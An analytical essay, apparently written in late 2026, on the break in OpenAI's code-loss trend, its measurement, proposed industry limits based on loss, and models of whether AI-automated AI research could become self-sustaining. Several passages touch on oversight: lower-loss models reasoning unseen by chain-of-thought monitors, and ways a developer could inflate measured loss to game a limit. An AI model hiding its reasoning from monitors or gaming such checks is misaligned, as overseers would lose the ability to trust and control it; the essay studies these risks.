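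The forecast is hard to prove wrong because it doesn't specify an ability, so almost any impressive new result in that range would seem to confirm it. Mowshowitz quotes the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky as saying that nobody had predicted which capabilities would appear at which loss.

### How sharp the break is

Cotra and Denain found for METR a sevenfold acceleration after February 2026, but its size depends on how they fit the trend. Different fits give factors from about four to ten, according to the Swedish news article *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (Techkoll, 2026).

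The starting point matters even more in a simple comparison of endpoints. From GPT-4 to GPT-5.2, the loss fell by about 0.009 a year, and from February to November 2026 it fell at a rate of about 0.147 a year, or 16 times as fast. Starting from GPT-3.5 instead includes GPT-4's large improvement and reduces the factor to four or five. All of these comparisons show an acceleration, but its estimated size varies widely.

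A straight line from GPT-3.5 to the model at 0.76 falls by roughly 0.055 a year. GPT-4 was well below that line, and GPT-5.2 was well above it, at 0.885 instead of about 0.81. On this reading, OpenAI got ahead of its average pace, fell behind and then caught up. Two endpoints aren't enough to show that the average pace is meaningful, but the three slopes, extended from 0.76 in November 2026, give very different dates for reaching a loss of 0.69.

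| Assumed pace | Fall in loss per year | Loss reaches 0.69 |
|---|---|---|
| METR's fit after the break | 0.156 | spring 2027 |
| Average since GPT-3.5 | 0.055 | early 2028 |
| METR's fit before the break | 0.022 | early 2030 |

All three dates depend on a loss of 0.69 being possible. Nobody knows the lowest possible loss for OpenAI's code, and further reductions should become harder as the loss approaches it.

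### Why the break doesn't refute a power law

As with the faster growth of compute after 2017, loss can start to fall faster over time while its power law in compute stays the same. To include better algorithms as well, suppose that

loss = k × (A × C)^(−0.05)

where C is the compute used in training and A is algorithmic efficiency, the amount of calculation with an old method that one FLOP now replaces. Researchers call the product A × C effective compute.

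METR's slopes give an estimate of how fast effective compute must have grown under this formula. A fall of 0.022 a year from a loss near 0.90 is 2.4 percent a year, which takes a 1.6-fold annual increase in effective compute. A fall of 0.156 a year from a loss near 0.82 is 19 percent, which takes roughly a 45-fold increase. If the loss has a floor of 0.5 and the part above it scales with an exponent of −0.15, the increases are 1.4-fold and 27-fold. The numbers depend on assumptions that outsiders can't check, but under both sets of assumptions effective compute must have started growing much faster.

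Better algorithms could supply part of that growth. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., 2025) puts scores from many benchmarks on one scale and estimates that algorithmic efficiency improves about sixfold a year. If A grew sixfold in 2026, larger training runs would have to supply the remaining factor of 7.5 in a 45-fold increase in effective compute. But that estimate is based on benchmark performance, so it includes post-training improvements that don't lower the loss. It also exceeds the 1.6-fold growth before 2026, which fits the view that OpenAI was putting its gains into reasoning and cheaper models at the time.

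Kaplan writes that most of the growth in capabilities in recent years has come from better algorithms. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, were trained with less than 10^26 operations (about 170 times Chinchilla's compute). Outside estimates of their compute had usually been too high. Kaplan still considers compute perhaps the most important resource for AI research, because finding better algorithms requires experiments.

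Changes in the training text could also bend the curve. If a developer includes more code, the loss on code falls faster than the loss on other text, and the same amount of compute produces a better result on OpenAI's test. Raschka expects some future gains in pretraining to come from unglamorous work such as deciding how much code to use.

Each cause would leave a different pattern in a chart of loss against training compute.

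| Cause | Expected pattern |
|---|---|
| Larger training runs | new models lie further along the old line |
| Better algorithms | new models lie below the old line on most kinds of text |
| More code in the training text | new models lie below the old line mainly on code |
| A real change in the returns to compute | a series of models trained with one method has a steeper slope beyond some amount of compute |

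OpenAI would need to publish the compute behind each model for anyone else to draw this chart.

### A backlog of research

The forum user gw offers a simpler account of the timing in *gw's Shortform* (2026), pointing out that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for about two years. Its president, Greg Brockman, then described Spud, a model from around March 2026, as two years of research coming to fruition at once. That date is close to METR's break. OpenAI could next have used its accumulated computing power for several larger runs. Outside estimates put the largest runs at three to four months, so one would fit in the five or six months between Spud and GPT-6.2 Astra.

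gw doesn't claim that this account is certainly right, but thinks METR should have included it as the explanation that others have to beat. It makes a testable prediction. Progress that comes from a backlog should slow once the backlog is gone, whereas a lasting increase in the speed of research should keep the loss falling at the new rate.

Anthropic's curve partly supports gw's explanation. Techkoll reports that METR added a comparison to its analysis after Kaplan's article came out. Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, but the change is less distinct, partly because its loss had kept falling in the years when OpenAI's was nearly flat. This fits gw's explanation, which implies a smaller break at a company without a long pause. But a backlog at OpenAI can't explain why Anthropic's loss also began to fall faster. The two companies used different test data, so it makes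 sense to compare the shapes of their curves but not their values.

Pachocki himself attributes the fall mainly to long-term research and investment in compute, according to DoNews, and gives automated research a smaller role.

### Doubts about the measurement

GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 used the same tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens. GPT-4o switched to one with a larger vocabulary, which changes the loss per token. Mowshowitz mentions a concern that OpenAI's chart may not correct for this.

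A small change in the tokenizer could change the loss enough to matter. Suppose GPT-4 splits a piece of code into 250 tokens with a loss of 0.91 per token, for a total of 227.5. If a new tokenizer splits the same code into 240 tokens, a model that predicts the code equally well has a loss of 227.5/240, or 0.948 per token. Using 4 percent fewer tokens has raised the loss per token by 0.038, which is more than the whole improvement from GPT-4 to GPT-5.2.

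An uncorrected tokenizer switch could have hidden real progress during the flat stretch, making it look flatter than it was. It can't explain the steep fall in 2026 unless OpenAI changed the tokenizer again. Dividing the total loss by the number of bytes of text removes the problem. In this example, both tokenizers would give the same loss per byte.

Ord also suspects that the shape of the chart may be an artefact of measurement. Mowshowitz thinks this is unlikely but possible, and notes that OpenAI admits it has only a small amount of held-out data. Ord further objects that OpenAI measured the loss on code, and recent models train on more code than older ones did, so the loss might exaggerate their general improvement. Lourie's experiments showed that the choice of test text can even change which of two models looks better.

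In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov tested the objection about code on open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. He measured their losses on separate collections of web pages, code and miscellaneous text, all newer than the models' training data, and adjusted for differences between tokenizers. The losses on the three collections were strongly correlated, and his main result hardly depended on which one he used.

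This weakens Ord's second objection but doesn't refute it. OpenAI's test uses only one company's codebase, and Ivanov found weaker correlations between individual datasets than between his collections of three. If a company trains its models on more code like its own, they could also improve more on that codebase than on code in general. The simplest check would be for OpenAI to publish the losses of the same 13 models on several other kinds of recent text.

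### Equal loss, unequal ability

Loss also leaves out much of what makes a finished model useful. o3 had a higher loss than GPT-4.5 but did better on many benchmarks, because it had learned to reason at length before answering. A model can give much better answers when it writes out its reasoning, but this doesn't change its measured loss. Techkoll reports that Kaplan said large-scale reinforcement learning also made models much more capable with almost no change in loss.

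Researchers often measure overall capability with an index that combines many benchmarks into one score, such as the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) or METR's own index. If the loss determined capability, both indexes should have bent upwards in early 2026. Neither did, according to a METR research note of December 5 that Techkoll describes.

The note suggests that models differ in how well the base model predicts text and in how much they gain from writing more tokens before they answer. OpenAI's progress could have come mostly from better use of tokens before 2026 and more from better base models afterwards. Suppose an index rises by 15 points a year. In the first year, 13 points come from better use of tokens and 2 from a better base model. In the second, 5 come from better use of tokens and 10 from a better base model. The index rises by the same amount in both years, even though the loss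 falls much faster in the second.

For the total to stay on trend, however, one source has to slow down at about the time the other speeds up. This would be a strange coincidence if the two were independent. It is more plausible if a company has limited researchers and compute and moves them from one to the other. METR presents the explanation as a hypothesis, in a format it reviews less thoroughly than its reports.

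Ivanov estimated how quickly capability improves when the loss doesn't change. He took 19 open-weight reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026, with 8 billion to a trillion parameters, and fitted

ECI = constant + b × (loss of the base model) + c × (release date)

The coefficient c, the annual gain for models whose base models have the same loss, was 6.9 ECI points (95 percent confidence interval 4.8 to 9.0). The best open-weight models improved by 13.3 points a year over the same period, so capability at fixed loss rose 52 percent as fast (interval 35 to 75 percent). At these rates, a ten-point gain takes about nine months for the best open-weight models and 17 months at fixed loss.

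The fit explains 90 percent of the variation in scores, but it uses only 19 models. Newer models also tend to have both lower losses and better post-training, so the effect of the loss is hard to separate from that of the date. The two rates describe somewhat different groups, since the first comes from all 19 models and the second only from those that set records. Ivanov found that using only one company's models could change the result considerably, though the change stayed within the error bars.

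### Limits set by loss

Pachocki wants AI developers to agree on common limits based on the loss and other measures. Nobody would cross a limit until researchers had reached a specific milestone in understanding and monitoring models. The developers would then set the next limit. As an example of a milestone, DoNews gives finding a successor to today's practice of reading a model's written reasoning for signs of bad behaviour. Aubard notes that the proposal had produced no agreement by late November.

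One argument for limiting how low the loss can go, rather than limiting benchmark scores, is that loss may bear directly on monitoring. 虎嗅网 describes an OpenAI study from November 10 which found that models with a lower loss were better at complex reasoning without writing it out. A monitor that reads the written steps can't see that reasoning. If the relation holds, a limit on loss would restrict that ability, even if models continued to improve in other ways.

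A limit on loss also has an advantage over a limit on training compute. If algorithmic efficiency grows sixfold a year, the effective compute allowed under a fixed compute limit also grows sixfold a year. Better pretraining algorithms don't weaken a fixed loss limit, because the loss already reflects them. Better post-training still weakens it, by 6.9 ECI points a year if Ivanov's estimate applies.

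Ivanov infers that a limit on loss could at most halve the speed of progress. Developers under such a limit would move effort to post-training and test-time compute, which might improve faster as a result. But they might also run out of improvements that work without a better base model, and then progress would slow by more than half. His data can't show which would happen, because none of the companies was working under a limit, and he doubts that results from open-weight models necessarily transfer to the leading closed ones.

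The proposal is most useful if dangerous abilities depend mainly on loss and appear at levels that people can predict. Neither assumption has much support. The comparison of o3 with GPT-4.5 shows that post-training can add abilities at the same or a higher loss, and Yudkowsky's remark applies to dangerous abilities as much as to mathematical ones.

Small steps would reduce the need to guess. If developers stopped for tests every time the loss fell by 0.02, they would make four stops between 0.76 and 0.68. Testers would then know roughly where a new ability that depended on the loss began, because it would have appeared since the previous stop. At METR's recent rate, each step would take about six weeks, which leaves little time to develop a new monitoring method unless the developers wait. Testers would still miss abilities they don't think to look for, and Pachocki expects current methods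 of checking models to become less reliable as the loss falls.

Companies would also have to measure the loss in a comparable way. Microsoft could report a loss of 0.819 for its MAI-2 base model on OpenAI's test only because Microsoft uses the same tokenizer as OpenAI and OpenAI had given it access to the data. DoNews reports that Microsoft's AI chief, Mustafa Suleyman, suggested using bits per byte for comparisons between other companies. Those companies would still need shared test data that none of them had trained on.

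A developer could also raise its model's measured loss on purpose. Ivanov's extreme example is a model that never produces the letter Z. Such a model gives some correct tokens a probability of zero, so its loss is infinite, yet it could be as capable as any other model. A less obvious method is to make the model underconfident. If it gives a correct token a probability of 70 percent instead of 80, the loss on that token rises from 0.22 to 0.36, but the token is still the most probable one. An inspector with access to the model could correct for simple underconfidence by rescaling the probabilities before measuring the loss, but would have more trouble finding a distortion that affected only certain tokens.

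## AI that does AI research and the threshold for self-sustaining growth

AI companies use their own models to write code, run experiments and look for better training methods, so each generation of models helps build the next. This feedback might have a threshold past which progress would keep speeding up without more chips, money or people, much as a network can grow by itself once it has a critical mass of users.

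### From Turing's pile to the intelligence explosion

Alan Turing raised the question in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950) by comparing minds to atomic piles, an early kind of nuclear reactor. A neutron that enters a small pile causes a disturbance that dies away, but in a large enough pile the disturbance keeps growing. Turing thought that most human minds were below the critical size, because an idea put to them produces less than one idea in reply on average. He asked whether anyone could build a machine above that size.

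I. J. Good, a statistician who had worked with Turing on wartime codebreaking, described the loop in 1965. He imagined a machine that far surpasses every person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so this machine could design a better one. Good called the result an intelligence explosion. His argument does not establish whether each improvement would be larger or smaller than the last.

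Eliezer Yudkowsky took up that gap in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), where he asked what return a mind gets when it invests its intelligence in becoming more intelligent. Progress sustains itself if each improvement leads to more than one further improvement of the same size, and dies away if it leads to fewer. How fast it grows also depends on how long each round takes. In the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team ran in 1942, each neutron led to only about 1.0006 further neutrons, but the output doubled about every two minutes because each round was so short, whereas a round of AI research takes months.

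### Human and chimpanzee brains

Yudkowsky drew much of his evidence from human evolution. Our ancestors separated from those of chimpanzees only six or seven million years ago. Since then natural selection has made the human brain three to four times as large and changed its design somewhat, and humans have developed farming, science and space travel. A modest change in brains seems to have produced an enormous change in ability, from which Yudkowsky inferred that the returns to better minds don't diminish sharply.

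The neuroscientist Suzana Herculano-Houzel made it possible to check the size of the change by dissolving brain tissue into an even suspension and counting the cell nuclei in samples of it.

| Animal | Brain mass | Neurons in the brain | Neurons in the cerebral cortex |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chimpanzee | about 0.4 kg | about 28 billion | about 6 billion |
| Human | 1.5 kg | 86 billion | 16 billion |
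| African elephant | 4.6 kg | 257 billion | 5.6 billion |

The chimpanzee figures are estimates from the pattern in other primates. The human brain fits that pattern, with about as many neurons as expected for a primate brain of its size, so the number of neurons did not jump above the primate trend. The elephant has three times as many neurons as a human, but nearly all of them are outside the cortex. The number of neurons in the cortex looks like a better guide to intelligence. But other researchers counted about 37 billion in the cortex of the long-finned pilot whale, more than twice the human number, so no neuron count marks the point at which a species acquires technology.

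Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, answered the argument in *Takeoff speeds* (2018). Evolution was not selecting chimpanzees for their ability to do science or build up technology, so their weakness at it is poor evidence of what a brain of that size could do. Once some of our ancestors could benefit from these skills, selection began to favour the skills, and they improved quickly. AI developers, by contrast, work on every useful skill they can measure. Christiano therefore expects them to build a mediocre AI researcher before a great one.

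Learning from one another may explain most of the difference. In 2007 Esther Herrmann and colleagues gave the same set of tests to 105 two-year-old children and 106 chimpanzees. They did about equally well on space, quantity and cause, but the children did about twice as well on communication and on learning by watching others.

If each generation of a species discovers one unit of know-how and passes on a share s of everything it knows, the total settles at 1/(1 − s). That is 2 units if s is 50 percent, 10 units at 90 percent and 100 units at 99 percent. If nothing is lost, the total grows without limit. Gradual improvements in learning can therefore move a species towards the threshold for self-sustaining growth, even if a larger brain brings only unremarkable gains.

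On this account, the comparison with chimpanzees is poor evidence about AI, because language models already learn from the writings of a whole civilisation and can't gain that advantage again. A weaker form of Yudkowsky's worry still applies, because evolution produced culture as a by-product, and AI developers could also produce an important ability that none of them was measuring.

### How much warning to expect

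Christiano defined a slow takeoff as one in which the world economy doubles over some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. He thought a slow takeoff was more likely than a fast one. Growth would still be far faster than it is today, but people would see the acceleration coming.

In a written debate in 2021, Yudkowsky accepted that some measures would probably improve smoothly all the way. He objected that nobody knows which point on the curve will bring an important ability, and he later raised the same objection about OpenAI's loss figures. Christiano asked him to predict a jump in anything measurable so that they could bet on it.

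Christiano and Yudkowsky did find one disagreement they could put numbers on. Christiano gave less than an 8 percent chance, and Yudkowsky more than 16 percent, that an AI would reach the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. Systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind did so in July 2025. Yudkowsky had thought this at least twice as likely, so someone who had trusted both men equally should now favour him by at least two to one. That is a small update from a single event, and it concerns the speed of progress more than its smoothness.

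### The threshold at r = 1

Economists' models of research make the threshold exact. Let A be the level of AI software, meaning how much a given set of chips can do with the best current methods, and let R be the research effort. Suppose software grows at the rate

(1/A) × dA/dt = R^λ / A^β

Here λ measures how much research speeds up with extra effort. It is below 1 if researchers duplicate one another's work. The exponent β measures how much harder the next improvement becomes as software gets better.

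First suppose people do all the research, and their effort grows at a steady rate n. Software's growth rate g then settles at the value that makes the top and bottom of the fraction grow at the same rate, so λn = βg. Therefore g = r × n, where r = λ/β is the number of times software doubles when research effort doubles once.

If AI running on a fixed stock of chips does all the research, doubling the software's efficiency doubles the number of AI researchers the chips can run. R is then proportional to A, and the growth rate is proportional to A^(λ−β). Each doubling of A multiplies the growth rate by 2^(λ−β), which is above 1 exactly when r is above 1. The table sets β to 1 and assumes that the first doubling takes a year.

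| r | Length of each doubling, compared with the last | Length of the tenth doubling | Time for ten doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 1.23 times | 6.5 years | 30 years |
| 0.95 | 1.04 times | 1.4 years | 11.7 years |
| 1.05 | 0.97 times | 9 months | 8.6 years |
| 1.5 | 0.71 times | 16 days | 3.3 years |

With r = 1.5, infinitely many doublings would take a total of 3.4 years. No real process can double forever, so r would have to fall as software approached the limits of what the chips can do.

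The formula for growth is smooth in every row, and research always has diminishing returns in the sense that each improvement is harder than the last. Yet progress slows down when r is below 1 and speeds up when r is above 1. This difference becomes clear only in the long run. Over the first ten doublings, the histories for r = 0.95 and r = 1.05 look much alike, and an index of AI capability might be too noisy to distinguish them for years.

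### Estimates of r

Since g = r × n, dividing a technology's past growth by the growth of the research effort behind it also gives an estimate of r.

The best-known figures come from *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), in which Nicholas Bloom and colleagues calculated that doubling the density of transistors on a chip took 18 times as much research effort by 2014 as in the early 1970s. These figures are evidence for an intelligence explosion, though people often cite them as evidence against one. Research effort grew by about 7 percent a year and density by about 35 percent, so r was about 5. For the American economy as a whole, the same study implies an r of about 0.3. Ideas became harder to find in both cases, but only chip density grew faster than the research effort behind it.

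Estimates for transistor density may not apply to AI software. *Estimating Idea Production* (Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho, 2024) puts r at about 0.8 for the chess program Stockfish, with a margin of error that includes 1. Epoch AI's estimate for computer vision was about 1.4. *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Eth and Davidson, 2025) compares the pace of software progress in several areas of computing with the growth in the number of researchers. It concludes that software probably improved faster than the number of researchers grew, which would put r above 1.

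Davidson and Tom Houlden later used a range for r from 0.4 to 3.6, centred on 1.2. With β = 1, each doubling would take 1.5 times as long as the last if r were 0.4, and a sixth as long if r were 3.6. If r is equally likely to fall anywhere in the range on a logarithmic scale, it has a 58 percent chance of exceeding 1.

Much of the uncertainty about r comes from counting researchers. If software efficiency doubles every year, r is 1.7 when the number of relevant researchers grows by 50 percent a year and 0.76 when it grows by 150 percent. Whether to count every author of a machine-learning paper or only the staff of the leading companies can therefore put r above or below 1.

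### Whether scarce compute stops the loop

Researchers also need chips to test their ideas, and in the past the supply of chips grew along with the number of researchers. An AI company can copy its AI researchers but can't copy its chips. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a formula from the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt in which software progress is proportional to

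L^0.55 × K^0.45

where L is research labour, human or AI, and K is the compute available for experiments. Doubling both inputs doubles the pace, but doubling labour alone raises it by only 46 percent. An r of 1.2, measured while both inputs grew together, therefore shrinks to 0.66 when compute stands still. To pass the threshold on fixed chips, r would have to exceed 1.8.

That formula assumes that labour can replace compute moderately well. Economists measure this by the elasticity of substitution, and the results depend heavily on it. The next table gives labour and compute equal weight and holds compute fixed.

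| Elasticity of substitution | Effort with 10 times the labour | 100 times | 1,000 times |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.8 times | 1.98 times | 2.00 times |
| 1 | 3.2 times | 10 times | 32 times |
| 2 | 4.3 times | 30 times | 266 times |

At 0.5, the formula is the same as Amdahl's law for a job half of which must run in sequence, so unlimited AI labour could at most double the effort.

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, estimated the elasticity from data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Using each company's total research compute, they got about 2.6, which would mean that labour could easily replace chips. When they instead measured compute by how many experiments it could run at the size of the leading models, which had grown enormously, the estimate fell to about zero, a value at which the loop would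 stall.

Data from four companies over a decade aren't enough to show which version is right. The answer depends mainly on whether researchers can learn what they need from small experiments. Jones predicted the curves for large Hex boards from those for small boards, which suggests that they often can, but developers who relied on Kaplan's results from small models trained large ones on too little text.

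Eth and Davidson answer that better algorithms also reduce the computing power each experiment needs. If every doubling of software also doubles the number of useful experiments the same chips can run, then K grows with A and the threshold returns to r = 1. This holds for experiments of a fixed difficulty, but not if each new generation has to be tested at its own, larger scale.

They also consider the months it takes to train a new model. Suppose r is 1.5, the first doubling takes a year and every doubling needs a new three-month training run. By the fifth doubling, the time per doubling falls to three months and stays at that level. Software would then improve 16-fold a year, which is very fast, but the pace would no longer increase. More efficient training could also shorten the runs, so training time may only delay the acceleration.

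### The speed-up at Anthropic

METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic between August and October 2026, interviewed about fifteen employees and studied internal data. They concluded that the company was improving its models about twice as fast on well-specified tasks as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though they would not have been surprised by a figure near 1.3 or 3. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the main public evidence is Anthropic's version of the ECI, which has risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8.

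Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, and drops to 1.4 when models from other companies are included. The drop may be because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because its rivals tune their models more closely to the benchmarks.

Outsiders can't judge the rest of the case and have to take METR's word for the most important conclusions. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence its staff found most informative, saying it could help other developers. METR also found no clear bottleneck ahead, but the analysis of bottlenecks is among the redacted parts, as Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI stands for recursive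 self-improvement).

The public data are also consistent with a different shape. In *dprkay's Shortform* (2026), a forum user replotted the index and found that it fits well with a jump at Mythos, Anthropic's largest family of models, followed by a slope 1.63 times as steep as before. If the old pace was 15 points a year, a gain of 29 points in the first year could come from a steady pace of 29 points a year, or from six months at the old pace, a jump of about 9 points and six months at the steeper slope. For the following year, the steady pace predicts another 29 points, while the jump with a steeper slope predicts 24. A jump alone would predict 15, but METR's analysis counts against that.

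METR guesses that AI is responsible for about 80 percent of the current acceleration, and is confident that faster growth in training compute is not the cause. Tadepalli objects that compute for experiments is a separate input. If AI makes researchers more productive, their company has good reason to buy them more chips. He calculates that counting those chips brings AI's share below half. With the formula above, doubling the pace takes 3.5 times the labour if experimental compute stays on its old trend, but twice the labour if that compute also doubles relative to trend.

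It is partly a matter of definition, since the company might not have bought the extra chips without AI. But chips bought with investors' money are an outside input, and a loop that needs them is not self-sustaining. Josh You, in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, puts the company's spending at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. Steady growth at that rate would support steady progress. Compute explains an acceleration only if the amount used for experiments began to grow faster, and total spending doesn't show whether it did because it also includes the cost of serving customers.

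### How much faster the researchers work

Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works out in three steps that if AI has doubled the overall pace, it has sped up the researchers by much more.

1. Progress comes from larger training runs as well as better algorithms. If each supplied half of it before, and only algorithms have accelerated, they must now improve three times as fast to double the total. If algorithms supplied two thirds, the factor is 2.5. She uses a range of 2 to 3 to allow for uncertainty about the speed-up and its cause.
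2. Finding algorithms takes both labour and compute. If the two matter equally and only labour has increased, it must have increased by the square of that factor, or 4 to 9 times.
3. Faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner, so the necessary increase keeps growing. Cotra's rough figure for today is tenfold.

Anthropic's staff informally report a gain of about twelvefold, which is closer agreement than one would expect from self-reports. Cotra had no part in METR's investigation and hasn't seen the unredacted version.

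In *Research acceleration* (2026), a post from November, OpenAI estimated that its agents completed without help 46 percent of the two-to-four-hour research tasks that staff gave them in October, up from 23 percent in March. In *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026), Udinmwen reports that the agents succeeded at 79 percent of jobs that involved monitoring training runs but failed at 75 percent of those that involved writing code to run models.

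Amdahl's law gives a rough estimate of how much such a rise speeds up research. If the tasks that agents complete took no human time and the others took as long as before, researchers would have worked 1.3 times as fast in March and 1.85 times as fast in October. They would work ten times as fast if agents completed 90 percent of the tasks, and twenty times as fast at 95 percent. A steady rise in the share of automated work therefore has its largest effect near the end, when few tasks still take human time. The real gains are smaller because people have to check the results, and because these tasks are only part of a researcher's job.

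eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* adds that more than half of the agents' successes on tasks of four to eight hours had needed at least one human intervention. Experiments per researcher reached a record in August, but available compute had grown too. OpenAI itself cautioned in an earlier *Research acceleration* post (2026), from September, that progress as a whole would probably not keep up with its measures of agent use.

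*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) had models and 24 human experts choose experiments for eight open-ended research problems, with the same coding agent carrying them out. Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient with compute as the best human attempt on each problem, and this efficiency had doubled about every three months since December 2025. With a fixed number of chips, choosing better experiments has the same effect as adding chips. Doubling every three months would multiply efficiency by 16 in a year, but the gains have to level off once few experiments are wasted. The eight problems were also small, and may not represent the large experiments on which leading models depend.

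### Why twice the speed leaves r unknown

A company can double its pace of progress with r well below 1. Suppose λ = 0.7 and β = 1, and AI makes research effort ten times as large and then stops improving. Software growth at first becomes about five times as fast, since 10^0.7 ≈ 5. As new ideas become harder to find, growth falls back towards its old rate once software is about five times ahead of its old trend. Someone who measured the pace during the first year would see a large acceleration.

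AI that keeps improving can produce a lasting speed-up, and that doesn't need r above 1 either. Suppose outside inputs make research effort grow at a rate n, and each 1 percent improvement in software adds another φ percent. Then g = r × (n + φg), which gives

g = rn / (1 − rφ)

Without help from AI, the rate would be rn, so the loop multiplies it by 1/(1 − rφ). (The same formula gives the total number of mistakes when each mistake causes others.) Progress sustains itself only if rφ reaches 1.

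| φ, the feedback from software to research | Lasting speed-up if r = 0.7 | Lasting speed-up if r = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1.2 times | 1.3 times |
| 0.4 | 1.4 times | 1.9 times |
| 0.6 | 1.7 times | 3.6 times |
| 0.8 | 2.3 times | 25 times |
| 1 | 3.3 times | no limit |

A doubled pace means that rφ is 0.5, which fits r = 0.7 with φ = 0.71 and r = 1.2 with φ = 0.42 equally well. In the first case, full automation would raise the speed-up to 3.3, where it would level off. In the second, progress would become self-sustaining once φ passed 0.83. The table describes settled rates, and a year of data may be too short for rates to settle. The break in OpenAI's loss trend is ambiguous in the same way.

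The table also helps show where Christiano and Yudkowsky disagree. If φ rises gradually, progress speeds up to 1.3, 1.9 and then 3.6 times the old rate before the threshold, which gives everyone warning. If a single new method takes φ from 0.2 to 0.9, there is no warning. So far the measured speed-up looks more like the gradual case.

Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, separates the loop into three links and reassesses each using the year's evidence. He now thinks that better models add much more research labour than he had believed, and that this labour adds more to total effort. His reason for the second change is that a large speed-up without faster growth in compute would rule out the strictest bottleneck, which depends on Tadepalli being wrong about experimental compute. He is only slightly more optimistic than before about how much capability each unit of effort adds.

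The loop sustains itself if the product of the three links exceeds 1. For example, suppose 1 percent more capability gives 1.5 percent more labour, 1 percent more labour gives 0.55 percent more effort, and 1 percent more effort gives 1.2 percent more capability. The product is 0.99, so close to 1 that a small error in any of the three numbers could change whether the loop sustains itself. Davidson calls the evidence for accelerating progress real but far from overwhelming. Even without acceleration, he expects full automation to make progress two to three times as fast, which he thinks is more than society can handle.

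Companies and regulators have adopted simpler thresholds. Anthropic's safety policy sets one at twice the fastest sustained rate of progress from before AI contributed much, if AI is plausibly the cause of the increase. Cotra thinks METR's findings show that the company has crossed it. Anthropic wrote in a stock-market filing in early November that it "may imminently meet" the threshold, and in an amended filing on November 10 that it had met it, judging by what it expects from future models. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) had found it plausible that the models of mid-July were already past the policy's early-warning threshold. A doubling is a sensible point at which to take precautions, but the feedback model doesn't behave differently there.

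More detailed records would help researchers estimate each link separately. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that companies report how much of their research AI performs and how they divide their compute. A slowdown in outside inputs would be the clearest test. If the growth of chips and staff halved while φ stayed the same, progress would eventually slow to half its previous rate in a loop below the threshold, but would keep accelerating in a loop above it.
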